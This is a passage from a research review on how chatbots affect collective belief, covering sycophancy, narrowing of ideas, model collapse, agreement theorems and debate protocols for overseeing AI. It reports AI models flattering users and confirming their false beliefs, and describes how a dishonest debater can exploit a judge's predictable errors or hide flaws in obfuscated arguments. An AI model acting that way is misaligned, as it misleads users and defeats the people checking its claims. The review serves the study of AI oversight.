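In Osler's account, Chail used Sarai as a tool to develop his plan, and it also seemed to be a companion who shared his beliefs. People often check their sense of reality against other people's. Someone who hears ringing may ask their partner whether they hear it too, and the answer is useful because the partner can listen for it independently. A chatbot's agreement can feel like the same kind of check even when the chatbot has no access to the thing in question.

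Osler admits she is speculating that Sarai's agreement helped turn Chail's delusion into action. She also says that readers who reject distributed cognition can still accept her practical point that false beliefs grow through repeated exchange. Her account is most useful for explaining why less sycophantic AI may not be enough. If a user says his mother is hiding an inheritance in a Swiss vault, the AI has no way to check. Sharma and colleagues' data fit this worry, since the most common subject of distortion was what other people were thinking or feeling. Even a perfectly honest AI has only the user's account of a family quarrel, though it can tell the user that.

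### Models that disagree and users who ask for criticism

Sycophancy varies enough between models to suggest that developers can reduce it. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in on facts half as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and it never gave in on stereotypes. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

Commercial pressure to make chatbots sycophantic may be weaker than users' favourable ratings of distorting conversations suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies as better. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as users want. If so, companies have little reason to make them more sycophantic,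 and perhaps not much to make them less so.

Users can also ask for criticism. The number experiment suggests that this helps, because people were more than twice as likely to find the rule when the AI chose sets that contradicted their guesses as when it had no instructions on how to choose. Sets chosen at random worked even better. But an AI that objects to everything is no more informative than one that agrees with everything, and users who expect objections on request may ignore them.

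It may be safer for users to keep their opinion to themselves or to ask the question both ways. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree with someone who asks whether films are getting longer, and equally likely to agree with someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. A user who tries both versions will see that the chatbot's agreement provides little evidence for either claim.

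### How private errors become collective ones

Unlike copying a single AI's answer, sycophancy doesn't give everyone the same error. In the earlier example of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, an AI that agreed with each person would leave every vote unchanged, and the majority would still be right 98% of the time.

A sycophantic AI makes the group less accurate when the group gives more weight to its more confident members. Weighting votes by confidence improved accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates, where confident judges were right more often than others. But suppose 20 of the 101 people consult a sycophantic AI, and five agreeing replies raise their confidence from 60% to 98%. If the group weights each vote as though the voter's confidence were accurate, each of the 20 counts for as much as nine or ten of the others. The group is then right only about 89% of the time,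 even though nobody has changed their answer.

The harm is greater when many people start with the same misconception and a sycophantic AI confirms it to each of them separately. They may think they have all checked it independently, and anyone who knows better has to persuade people who are now almost certain. If these people publish the misconception, later AI systems may learn from it, which would add the double counting described by the lock-in model to the errors that began in private conversations.

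## Does widespread use narrow the range of ideas?

A group can correct a mistaken belief more easily when some of its members doubt it, because doubters look for evidence that nobody else has a reason to collect. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two researchers in Australia, suspected a bacterium, and their work eventually proved them right about most ulcers. If every doctor had learned about ulcers from one source that mentioned only stress and acid, the discovery might have taken much longer.

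People may drop a view because the evidence went against it, as most doctors eventually did with the stress theory, or because they stopped hearing about it. A measure of variety falls in the same way in both cases, so a narrower range of ideas doesn't by itself show harm.

### A test on real ChatGPT conversations

If feedback between people and AI entrenches beliefs, as in the lock-in model, people's ideas should become more alike as they use AI, and each new version that learns from those people should speed up the convergence. Qiu and colleagues looked for both effects in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT's models, held through another website over about a year.

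The study used a language model to pick out 5.4 million concepts, short phrases such as "climate change", and sorted them into a tree in which small clusters of related concepts join into larger, more general ones. Its main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest cluster that contains two concepts drawn at random from people's messages. "Abortion" and "contraception" might share a small cluster, while "abortion" and "income tax" might meet only near the top of the tree. The score is 0 if all the concepts are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. It is logarithmic, so a score of 0.5 means that two concepts typically share a cluster of about 2,300 out of the 5.4 million. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

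Over the year, the variety of these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, variety fell among both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have started using the two models for different tasks, but doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

To test whether new versions made a difference, the researchers used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences, such as a slow change in who uses the site, should not produce a sudden bend. The researchers had enough data for three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. On the main measure, variety turned downward at all three. Other measures gave broadly similar results for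 two of the dates but mixed results for the last GPT-3.5 update, where one turned upward.

The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after updates. The estimated effect on variety was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure p was .07, meaning that if updates had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 7% of the time. Neither significant result would remain significant after a strict correction for running six tests.

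### Other explanations for the drops

A kink design can rule out gradual changes, but a new version can itself change who uses a site and why. A version that is better at some task attracts people who want that task done, and others may leave for a rival chatbot. A big news story near one of the release dates could also have sent many people to the same subject. Following individual users helps address changes in who uses the site, but only among the heaviest users. The weaker results for that group suggest that a changing mix of people may account for part of the drop.

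Even if the new versions caused the drops, learning from users may not be the reason. Developers change many things between versions. For example, a model that gives blander answers about politics could narrow what people write about, even if it had not learned from users. To isolate the feedback loop, researchers would need to compare versions that had learned from recent users with otherwise similar versions that had not, and outsiders don't know which versions those are. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence early-stage.

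The results also don't show that anyone came to believe something false. Lineage diversity measures which concepts people mention, not what they believe about them. A user who asks ChatGPT to defend the death penalty and one who asks it to attack the death penalty will produce many of the same concepts. Lineage diversity also doesn't measure confidence, although the lock-in model's central prediction is that confidence grows. It would fall if people stopped asking about a hoax because they had learned it was false.

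### How varied are AI answers?

AI is more likely to narrow people's ideas if its answers contain less variety than the sources they replace. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by testing 27 models on 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries.

They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as a request for an essay about democracy. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped together claims that implied each other. The researchers then scored each model with Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. If pᵢ is the share of claims that have meaning i, the score is

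exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally common claims score 4, but the score falls to about 2.6 if one claim makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, because the model mostly repeats one claim. A sample of a given size misses more claims when a model's output is more varied, just as a short walk misses more species in a rainforest than in a wheat field. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the models' samples until they were about equally complete.

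Later versions gave more varied answers in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. But every model scored below the first 40 web pages that a Google search returned for the topic. GPT-5 had the highest average score of any model, at 2,621, while the search pages scored 3,110, about 19% more. Wright and colleagues consider this gap a minimum, because their sample of web pages was less complete than their samples of AI answers.

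Letting models retrieve web pages raised their scores by about 70% on average. Larger models scored lower, with small models about 24% above medium ones and large models about 20% below them. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more and so keep repeating the standard account.

The comparison with Google probably overstates the variety people get from search, because few people read 40 results. If everyone opens the same two or three pages, searchers as a group could see less variety than people who ask GPT-5 in 200 different ways. The study shows how much variety the web offers, but not how much of it people found before chatbots.

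Hill-Shannon diversity also counts false claims, so a model could raise its score by making things up. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) looked only at valid answers and found that leading models often gave a few standard ones when many were possible. Newer models can therefore produce more varied claims than older ones and still leave out many valid answers.

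The models' omissions follow a pattern. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers with claims in the English and local-language Wikipedias. The English version had significantly more influence on the answers for five countries, and the local version for none. People who ask in English about an event in one of those five countries are likely to miss some of the same local knowledge, so it is harder for them to notice the gap by comparing answers.

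### Model collapse

Models could become narrower over time if they are trained on text that earlier models wrote. Suppose a model is trained on 100 medical records, two of which describe a rare disease, and then writes 100 new records, each with a 2% chance of describing it. There is a 13% chance that none of the new records describes the disease. A second model trained only on those records would then have no information about the disease, and neither would any model after it. If a few cases survive the first round, they can still be lost in a later one. After ten rounds, the disease has disappeared about 70% of the time.

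Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts their finding that training models indiscriminately on AI output made rare events disappear from what the models produced and narrowed its range. The danger is clearest when each new batch of AI text replaces the human data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse did not occur when AI text accumulated alongside the human data. In the medical example, the two original cases then remain available in every round. Random error also builds up more slowly, because each new batch joins a growing pile. The second batch is half of the pile when it arrives, the third is a third, and so on. Since variance depends on the square of these shares, the total variance in the estimated frequency of the disease, as a multiple of its value in the human data alone, is at most

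1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that if each new batch of model-generated data is added to the earlier data, the variance never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its original value. If each batch replaces the last, the variance is nearly ten times its original value by the tenth batch.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) defines collapse differently. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a model collapses if its errors keep growing from one generation to the next, whereas in *Strong Model Collapse* it collapses if AI data stop it from improving as it would on human data alone. The later paper proves, for a simplified type of model, that this second kind of collapse generally persists in a mixture of human and AI data unless the AI share shrinks towards zero. Despite the apparent contradiction, both results can hold,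 because errors can stop growing and still never fall below a certain level. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that an earlier proof showed that a large enough share of human data is sufficient to prevent collapse, but some readers have taken it to show that such a share is necessary.

By 2026, researchers largely agreed that training only on AI output leads to collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this inevitable, but describes conflicting findings about mixtures of human and AI data. Some studies found that a small share of AI data can do damage, and others found that keeping the human data limits the damage. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), retaining even 1% human data changes the long-run outcome. It is still uncertain how much a realistic mixture reduces quality. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out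 that the theory treats models as a single chain, each learning from the one before, whereas thousands of real models learn from and add to the same pool of text.

Accumulation describes the real situation better than replacement, because developers can still use text from before ChatGPT. Wright and colleagues also measured rising variety, which suggests that models released up to 2025 had not undergone a general collapse. But old text can't supply rare cases from new subjects. People already publish less on Stack Overflow, and if they publish less about new software or new diseases, human writing may be a small share of the evidence on the subjects where models have most to learn.

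### Narrowing in science and writing

People who write with AI often produce better work, but it is more like everyone else's. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which story ideas from an AI raised the rated creativity of individual stories but made different writers' stories more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that Padmakumar and He found the same loss of variety in argumentative essays. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. This change in style doesn't stop a group from finding its mistakes.

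Science offers a better test, because the range of topics researchers study affects which errors they can discover. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, using a language model to place each paper on a kind of map with papers on similar subjects close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of the map than samples of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI study were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more researchers were working on the same problem without learning from each other.

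Most of this AI was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, and the researchers have only preliminary results for chatbots. They think scientists use AI mainly where data are plentiful, and so crowd into those areas. They accept that crowding can help by encouraging people to replicate and extend results, but worry that it draws attention away from new questions.

This result doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that use AI share methods and vocabulary, so they would probably be closer together on the map even if their subjects were as varied as those of other papers. Papers that use AI also made up only 0.75% of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the total range of topics could have stayed the same or grown.

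Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied whole disciplines instead, comparing the scientific terms in random pairs from 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025. The variety of terms stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. It also seemed to fall sharply in health and life sciences after 2022, but most of that drop came from journals standardising their formats, as the researchers found when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles. Word choice did change after 2022. "Delve", for instance, became common and then less so in 2025.

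Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found a clearer loss of originality by matching passages. They compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields with samples of work from the previous five years, keeping the sample size fixed so that the growth of the literature could not create extra matches. Two passages matched if they were very close in meaning but had no five consecutive words in common. On average, the share of a paper's text that matched recent work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The number of matched passages that stated essentially the same scientific idea rose more than fivefold. A second database showed a similar but smaller rise in matching text.

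This is compatible with what Bekkerman and colleagues found, because two random papers usually have little in common, and a few more near-matches among millions of pairs would hardly change the average. The rise is harder to blame on chatbots because it began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Doron-Arad and Mossel suspect that AI has accelerated an older trend, but they don't claim to have shown it.

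Some evidence suggests that AI can also widen what scientists read. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who draft papers with AI consult and cite more diverse work, including books and newer, less-cited papers. These scientists may have been more curious to begin with. Still, a scientist can write in the same style as everyone else while drawing on a wider range of evidence.

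### How much of the feedback loop has anyone observed?

Experiments have established that AI answers can change people's beliefs, and there is good evidence that large amounts of AI-written text reach the web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language web pages newly published between August 2022 and May 2025 and ran them through an AI-text detector. By May 2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as wholly or partly AI-written, compared with almost none before ChatGPT.

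In months with more AI text, websites were more similar in meaning. AI-written sites were also 33% more similar to one another than the other sites were. Both groups still scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical, so most sites had little in common. These comparisons can't establish that AI caused the similarity. AI-written sites may cover a narrower set of subjects, such as product advice, and similarity scores of this kind may partly reflect text length, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) suggests. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in factual accuracy as AI text spread, though 75% of the Americans they surveyed thought it was exposing them to more false information.

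There is much less evidence about the next step, in which text from the web goes back into AI models. Models trained on recent web pages will almost certainly absorb some of this text, but developers seldom disclose exactly what they train on, and they can filter their data. Dolezal and colleagues expect little effect on the later stages of training, which mostly use newly made data. Nobody outside the companies has traced a belief from an AI answer into someone's writing, then into a new model, and then to other people.

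WildChat is the only evidence here on the complete feedback loop in real use, and it shows that what people wrote changed, but not why. AI companies could run a better test by randomly giving users an old or new version of a chatbot and following them for months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could do something similar with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen volunteers. If the researchers also asked factual questions with known answers, they could tell whether people whose ideas became less varied had given up errors or true beliefs.

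## When does dialogue provably lead to the truth?

Experiments can show how often dialogue leads people to the truth, but not whether it must. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some kinds of dialogue must succeed if the people or machines involved meet exact conditions. Many of these theorems guarantee only agreement, and the smaller number that guarantee accurate agreement require stronger conditions. An ordinary conversation with a chatbot fails at least one condition of each theorem, though not always the same one.

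### Why perfectly rational people must agree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't agree to disagree. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), illustrates the theorem with two people, Alice and Bob, who each estimate the chance that extraterrestrial life exists. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.
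2. They have a common prior, meaning that they would give every possibility the same probability if neither had seen any evidence.
3. Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Their estimates must then be equal, even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen. Bob's estimate is evidence for Alice because he started from the same assumptions as she did and must have had a reason to arrive at it.

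In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how people can reach the same estimate by talking. Alice announces her estimate, Bob revises his and announces the result, Alice revises hers, and so on. If the number of possible states of the world is finite, they eventually agree.

Suppose Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin, see only their own result, and estimate what share of the two coins landed heads. Alice sees heads. Bob's coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so she says 75%. She would have said 25% if she had seen tails, so Bob can work out what her coin shows. His own shows tails, so he says 50%, and Alice agrees. They have reached the right answer by sharing only their estimates.

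Chatbot use violates the assumption of a common prior. A user doesn't know what a chatbot would have answered without its evidence, so they can't infer that evidence from its answer. A chatbot trained on human writing may well share many of its users' starting assumptions, which makes agreement easier but not more reliable. Two people who start from the same false assumption can satisfy the conditions of Aumann's theorem and still be wrong, and Aaronson concedes that it seems difficult to prove anything if a shared prior doesn't match reality.

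### How two people can agree and miss the answer

Alice and Bob are now asked how likely it is that their coins match. Alice sees heads, so the coins match only if Bob's is heads too, and she says 50%. She would also have said 50% if she had seen tails, so Bob learns nothing from her estimate. Bob says 50% for the same reason. They agree at once, and the dialogue stops because neither has any reason to revise. If either had said what their coin showed, the other would have known the answer for certain.

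Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the same example in *Collaborative Prediction*, with random bits instead of coins. It illustrates that people can agree without having combined what they know, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis already knew in 1982.

The example depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Bob's coin lands heads 60% of the time, Alice says 60% when she sees heads and 40% when she sees tails, so Bob can work out what she saw. If it lands heads 50.1% of the time, she says 50.1% or 49.9%. Bob could still work it out in theory, but in practice people round their estimates, and he would hear "about 50%" either way.

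### How quickly agreement comes

Aaronson asked how long such a conversation would have to last. He expected the answer to explain why honest, rational people still disagree, since they might need to exchange nearly everything they know. Instead he proved that approximate agreement comes quickly. For Alice and Bob to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

1/(δε²)

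messages. To be within 25 percentage points at least 75% of the time, they need at most 64 messages. To be within 10 points at least 90% of the time, they need at most 1,000. The limit is the same however much each of them knows.

The proof uses the average of the squared estimate over all the situations Alice and Bob might be in. This average rises as they learn more, because their estimates move towards 0 or 1. As long as they would differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so the probability of such a disagreement must eventually fall below δ. Rough messages such as "high", "medium" and "low" also work, but the limit on the number of messages is then higher.

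Real arguments don't work this way. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but in real life she would be pleased if he moved to 15%.

Since the length of the conversation can't explain the difference, Aaronson attributes it to the assumption of a common prior. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson had argued that people have little excuse for different priors, because someone who would have held the opposite opinion with different genes has little reason to trust the opinion their genes gave them. Aaronson replies that nothing in physics, biology or neuroscience predicts a common prior, and that a person's prior is part of what makes them who they are.

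The speed limit also assumes that each message is the speaker's honest estimate. A sycophantic chatbot violates this assumption. If it adopts the user's opinion, the two agree within a message or two without combining what they know.

### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

Perfect rationality also requires far too much computation. Aaronson found a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate it, but the number of steps grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion when δ and ε are both 0.1.

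*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption of perfect rationality with a form of calibration. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new case every day, taking turns to state a prediction, and both learn the outcome at the end of the day. The doctor is "conversation-calibrated" if, on the days when the model predicts 70% and the doctor then answers 40%, the predicted event happens 40% of the time, and if the doctor's answers are equally accurate for every other pair of numbers. The model must meet the same standard when it replies to the doctor. Neither needs a prior or any knowledge of how the other makes predictions.

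This is enough to recover Aaronson's limit. Over a long enough series of days, the two come within ε of each other in at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. On days when the model predicts 70% and the doctor 40%, the doctor's Brier score is better by (0.7 − 0.4)², or 0.09. Every disagreement larger than ε therefore improves the score by more than ε², which can't continue forever. The final predictions are more accurate than either party's opening ones, and the gain is larger after longer conversations. The researchers also show how to turn any existing model into one that meets the standard, and extend the result to larger groups and to doctors who only name the treatment they would choose.

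Improvement can still stop well short of the truth. Suppose Alice and Bob both say every day that there is a 50% chance their coins match. If the coins match on half of the days, both are perfectly conversation-calibrated, but they learn nothing from each other.

Ordinary chatbot use violates the calibration condition, because a chatbot seldom finds out whether its answer was right and sycophancy distorts its answer in response to what the user has just said. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, model the distortion as

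reported estimate = 0.5 + c × (own estimate − 0.5) + λ × (the other party's last estimate − 0.5)

Here c is above 1 for an overconfident AI, and λ measures how strongly the other party's opinion influences the AI. Suppose c is 1, λ is 0.5 and the AI's own estimate is 40%. If the user has just said 90%, the AI reports 60%, which is above 50% like the user's estimate. In the researchers' simplified setting, a correction learned from past outcomes can recover the AI's own estimate, provided it uses both what the AI said and what the other party said.

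They then tested four OpenAI models on small mazes. Two copies of a model each saw half of the maze and took turns advising on the next move. For three of the four models, stating probabilities worked no better than just naming a move. Correcting the probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds. The gain for GPT-5.4-nano was less impressive than it looks, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time, and a crude rule based on that fact did about as well. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule.

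People also fall short of the ideal. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, participants did not always follow an AI that was more accurate than they were.

### When agreement is also accurate

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that people agree on is approximately correct. *Collaborative Prediction* gives the most general answer so far for dialogues in which people exchange predictions. It compares the outcome with a benchmark, a set of rules that could use both parties' evidence at once. One such set contains every weighted sum of the available clues, with a limit on how large the weights can be. The final predictions are, in the long run, at least as accurate as the best rule in the benchmark if two conditions hold:

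- Whenever some rule that uses both parties' evidence predicts better than always stating the average, some rule that uses only one party's evidence also does better than the average, even if only slightly. The researchers call this the weak learning condition.
- Each party predicts as well as the best rule available to it, on every set of days that share the same pair of latest predictions. This is a stronger version of conversation calibration.

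Weighted sums satisfy the weak learning condition. For example, the share of heads is a weighted sum of what the two coins show, and each coin is a useful clue to it. A rule that checks whether the coins match does not satisfy the condition, because seeing only one coin doesn't help predict the answer, even though seeing both settles it. Collina and colleagues also prove that their approach requires the condition. For any benchmark that fails it, there are cases in which both parties predict as well as they can from their own evidence and still do worse than the best joint rule.

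If two perfectly rational people with a common prior reach agreement, they will be at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of their evidence, whatever that prior is. This holds even when they are asked whether their coins match, but no weighted sum of two fair coins predicts a match better than a constant 50%. In that case, the result only guarantees that they will do at least as well as someone with no evidence who always answers 50%.

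*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that parties who must choose an action can agree on one immediately and still earn a tiny reward. For example, when the best plan for sharing information would take ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers, the action they agree on may earn only 1/32, where the maximum reward is 1. They could keep talking until the agreed action would never change again, but this can take far longer than sending everything they know.

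One proposal is for the parties to design their messages around the decision instead of trading opinions. Each party sorts its possible observations into a few categories that matter for the decision, then reports which category its actual observation falls into. This works whenever a short, useful exchange exists, which includes every case that meets the weak learning condition and some others.

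Ordinary conversation has an advantage here, because people can state their evidence. Someone who wants to know whether a spare part fits their washing machine has a matching problem much like the one with the coins, and can solve it by telling the chatbot which machine they own. But more talk doesn't always help. When Shi and colleagues had two of their models send each other full written responses about the maze, the pair almost never solved it, although one of the two could solve more than 85% of the mazes when given the whole map.

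The accuracy theorem assumes a long series of similar predictions with known outcomes, which chatbot use lacks. For example, when a person asks once whether to change jobs, neither the person nor the chatbot gets a record to learn from.

### Debate as a proof procedure

The agreement theorems assume that both parties are trying to be accurate, while debate is for cases where one of them may be lying. Irving, Christiano and Amodei claimed in 2018 that a judge with limited abilities can decide much harder questions by watching two perfect debaters than by reading one side's argument.

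They made the claim precise with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a program that must finish in a reasonable time. If it reads a single written proof, the judge can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. With a debate, it can settle problems in PSPACE, which a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps only after an astronomically long time. (Most researchers believe that PSPACE is the larger class, though nobody has proved it.)

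The proof relies on the idea that a lie about a large problem must depend on a lie about some small part of it. Suppose a debater claims to know the sum of a million numbers, and the judge has no time to add them.

1. The debater must state the sum of each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the claimed total.
2. If the total is false, at least one of the half-sums is false too. The opponent points to it.
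3. The debater must now split that half in the same way.
4. After at most 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge looks it up.

The judge catches the lie with 20 additions and one look-up. A debater whose total is true can answer truthfully at every split and will pass the judge's checks whichever half the opponent picks.

An ordinary chatbot conversation has no opponent, so the user sees only one side's answer and has to guess which part to question. Asking a second chatbot for criticism comes closer to a debate, but the theorem assumes an opponent that is trying to win and always finds the flaw.

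### Flaws that neither side can find

The opponent in the example can always find the false half by adding up the numbers itself. Suppose instead that it can't check the halves and knows the total is wrong only because it found the right one another way. If every split has one false half and the opponent guesses which it is, it will guess correctly every time in about one in a million debates.

Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a flaw that neither debater can locate. An honest opponent can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is sound. A judge who accepts such complaints will reject sound arguments, while one who dismisses them will accept obfuscated ones.

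Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed protocols that require less of the honest side. Carro and colleagues describe a 2023 version in which both debaters have limited computing power and the judge has even less. In this line of work, the task is a computation that sometimes needs a human judgement, and the protocol detects a wrong answer with only a few such judgements. In a 2026 paper, the same group studies how much human oversight a debate requires.

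Their 2025 protocol addresses obfuscated arguments. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The estimator can cast doubt on an argument without finding the flaw. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument is only about 37% likely. To defend its claim, the prover has to identify a part where the estimate is wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent. However, the proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates for the parts don't overturn the conclusion. A long argument that depends on every step may not be stable.

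### Judges with predictable errors

These proofs usually assume that the judge gets the small steps right. Occasional random slips do limited harm, because they can be corrected by taking the majority verdict of several judges, or of one judge on several occasions. Predictable errors are much more dangerous. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

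Suppose, for example, that a debate is about the sum of a million numbers and the judge always misreads 7 as 1. A dishonest debater picks a 7 somewhere in the list and claims a total that is 6 too low. At every split, it puts the error in the half that contains this 7. The opponent correctly challenges that half until only the 7 is left. The dishonest debater claims that it is a 1, and the judge looks it up and agrees. The dishonest debater wins this way every time, even if the judge reads every other digit perfectly.

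Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries may reduce the problem, since judges who misread different digits can outvote one another. A persuasive AI that has learned which mistakes people commonly make can also mislead chatbot users in this way, even without a debate.

### Checking the claims of a single AI

Most chatbot users talk to one AI, with no opponent to argue against it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what such a user can establish by questioning the AI. They build on interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s. These are dialogues in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. In a good interactive proof, the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does, and usually accepts a true one if the prover is honest. The paper's version allows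 for a human verifier who makes mistakes.

Their main example is an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance.

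Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. Each pass multiplies the evidence by

1/(1 − c(1 − q))

To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the organiser waits until the evidence reaches 20. The 5% limit holds no matter how cleverly the AI answers.

For the schedule, the method is hardly worth using. If only one of 20 requirements fails, a random check misses it 95% of the time, so even a perfect checker needs 59 random checks. Checking each requirement once would take 20 and give a definite answer. Longer reviews also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. If the AI answers adequately 99% of the time and the organiser checks correctly 99% of the time, the organiser needs 60 checks, and the theorem guarantees only about a 30% chance that a conflict-free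 schedule will pass.

Random checks work well when each one is likely to expose any falsehood. To test whether an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can multiply both the original tables and the AI's answer by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. This quick test, devised by Rūsiņš Freivalds, exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, so five passes leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with doing the whole multiplication by hand, given the same total effort.

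| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong answer | Lowest chance of accepting a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Full multiplication by hand | 6.2% | 93.8% |

The figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people carry out each task, and nobody has measured that reliability. The paper's experiments used AI systems instead of people. Answers that the AI verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

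Ordinary chatbot use doesn't meet the requirement that each check have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" or telling it to explain itself has no known chance of doing so, because a model can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, such replies may guide later checks but add no evidence. Running a program the chatbot wrote or opening a source it cited is a real check, but its chance of exposing an error is usually unknown.

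Users also tend to base their next question on the last answer, which lets the chatbot steer them away from its mistakes. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues propose mixing questions prompted by the conversation with randomly chosen checks. If half the rounds in the multiplication example were random tests and the rest followed the user's hunches, a perfect checker would need 11 passes instead of five to keep the risk below 5%.

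## Can truth be defined as what survives dialogue?

In the theorems about dialogue, truth is separate from the conversation. Whether Alice and Bob's coins match doesn't depend on what they agree on. Some philosophers have proposed instead that being true is the same thing as winning agreement or withstanding challenge. If they are right, a properly conducted dialogue could not miss the truth, and a machine that argued well enough would find it.

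Four different claims are easy to confuse here. Suppose some engineers are discussing whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry.

- On the agreement view, a claim is true if the people discussing it end up agreeing on it. The bridge can carry the lorry if the engineers finally agree that it can.
- On the defence view, a claim is true if it withstands every objection that arguers with limited time, skill and evidence can raise. The bridge can carry the lorry if no critic can defeat the case that it can.
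- On the inquiry view, a claim is true if unlimited inquiry, including observation and experiment, would settle on it. The engineers can load the bridge and watch what happens.
- On the independence view, a claim is true or false whatever anyone concludes, and dialogue only provides evidence about it. What the bridge can carry depends on its steel.

The inquiry view and the independence view imply the same answer about the bridge, because a test load would settle the question. They lead to different answers only if there are truths that no inquiry could discover.

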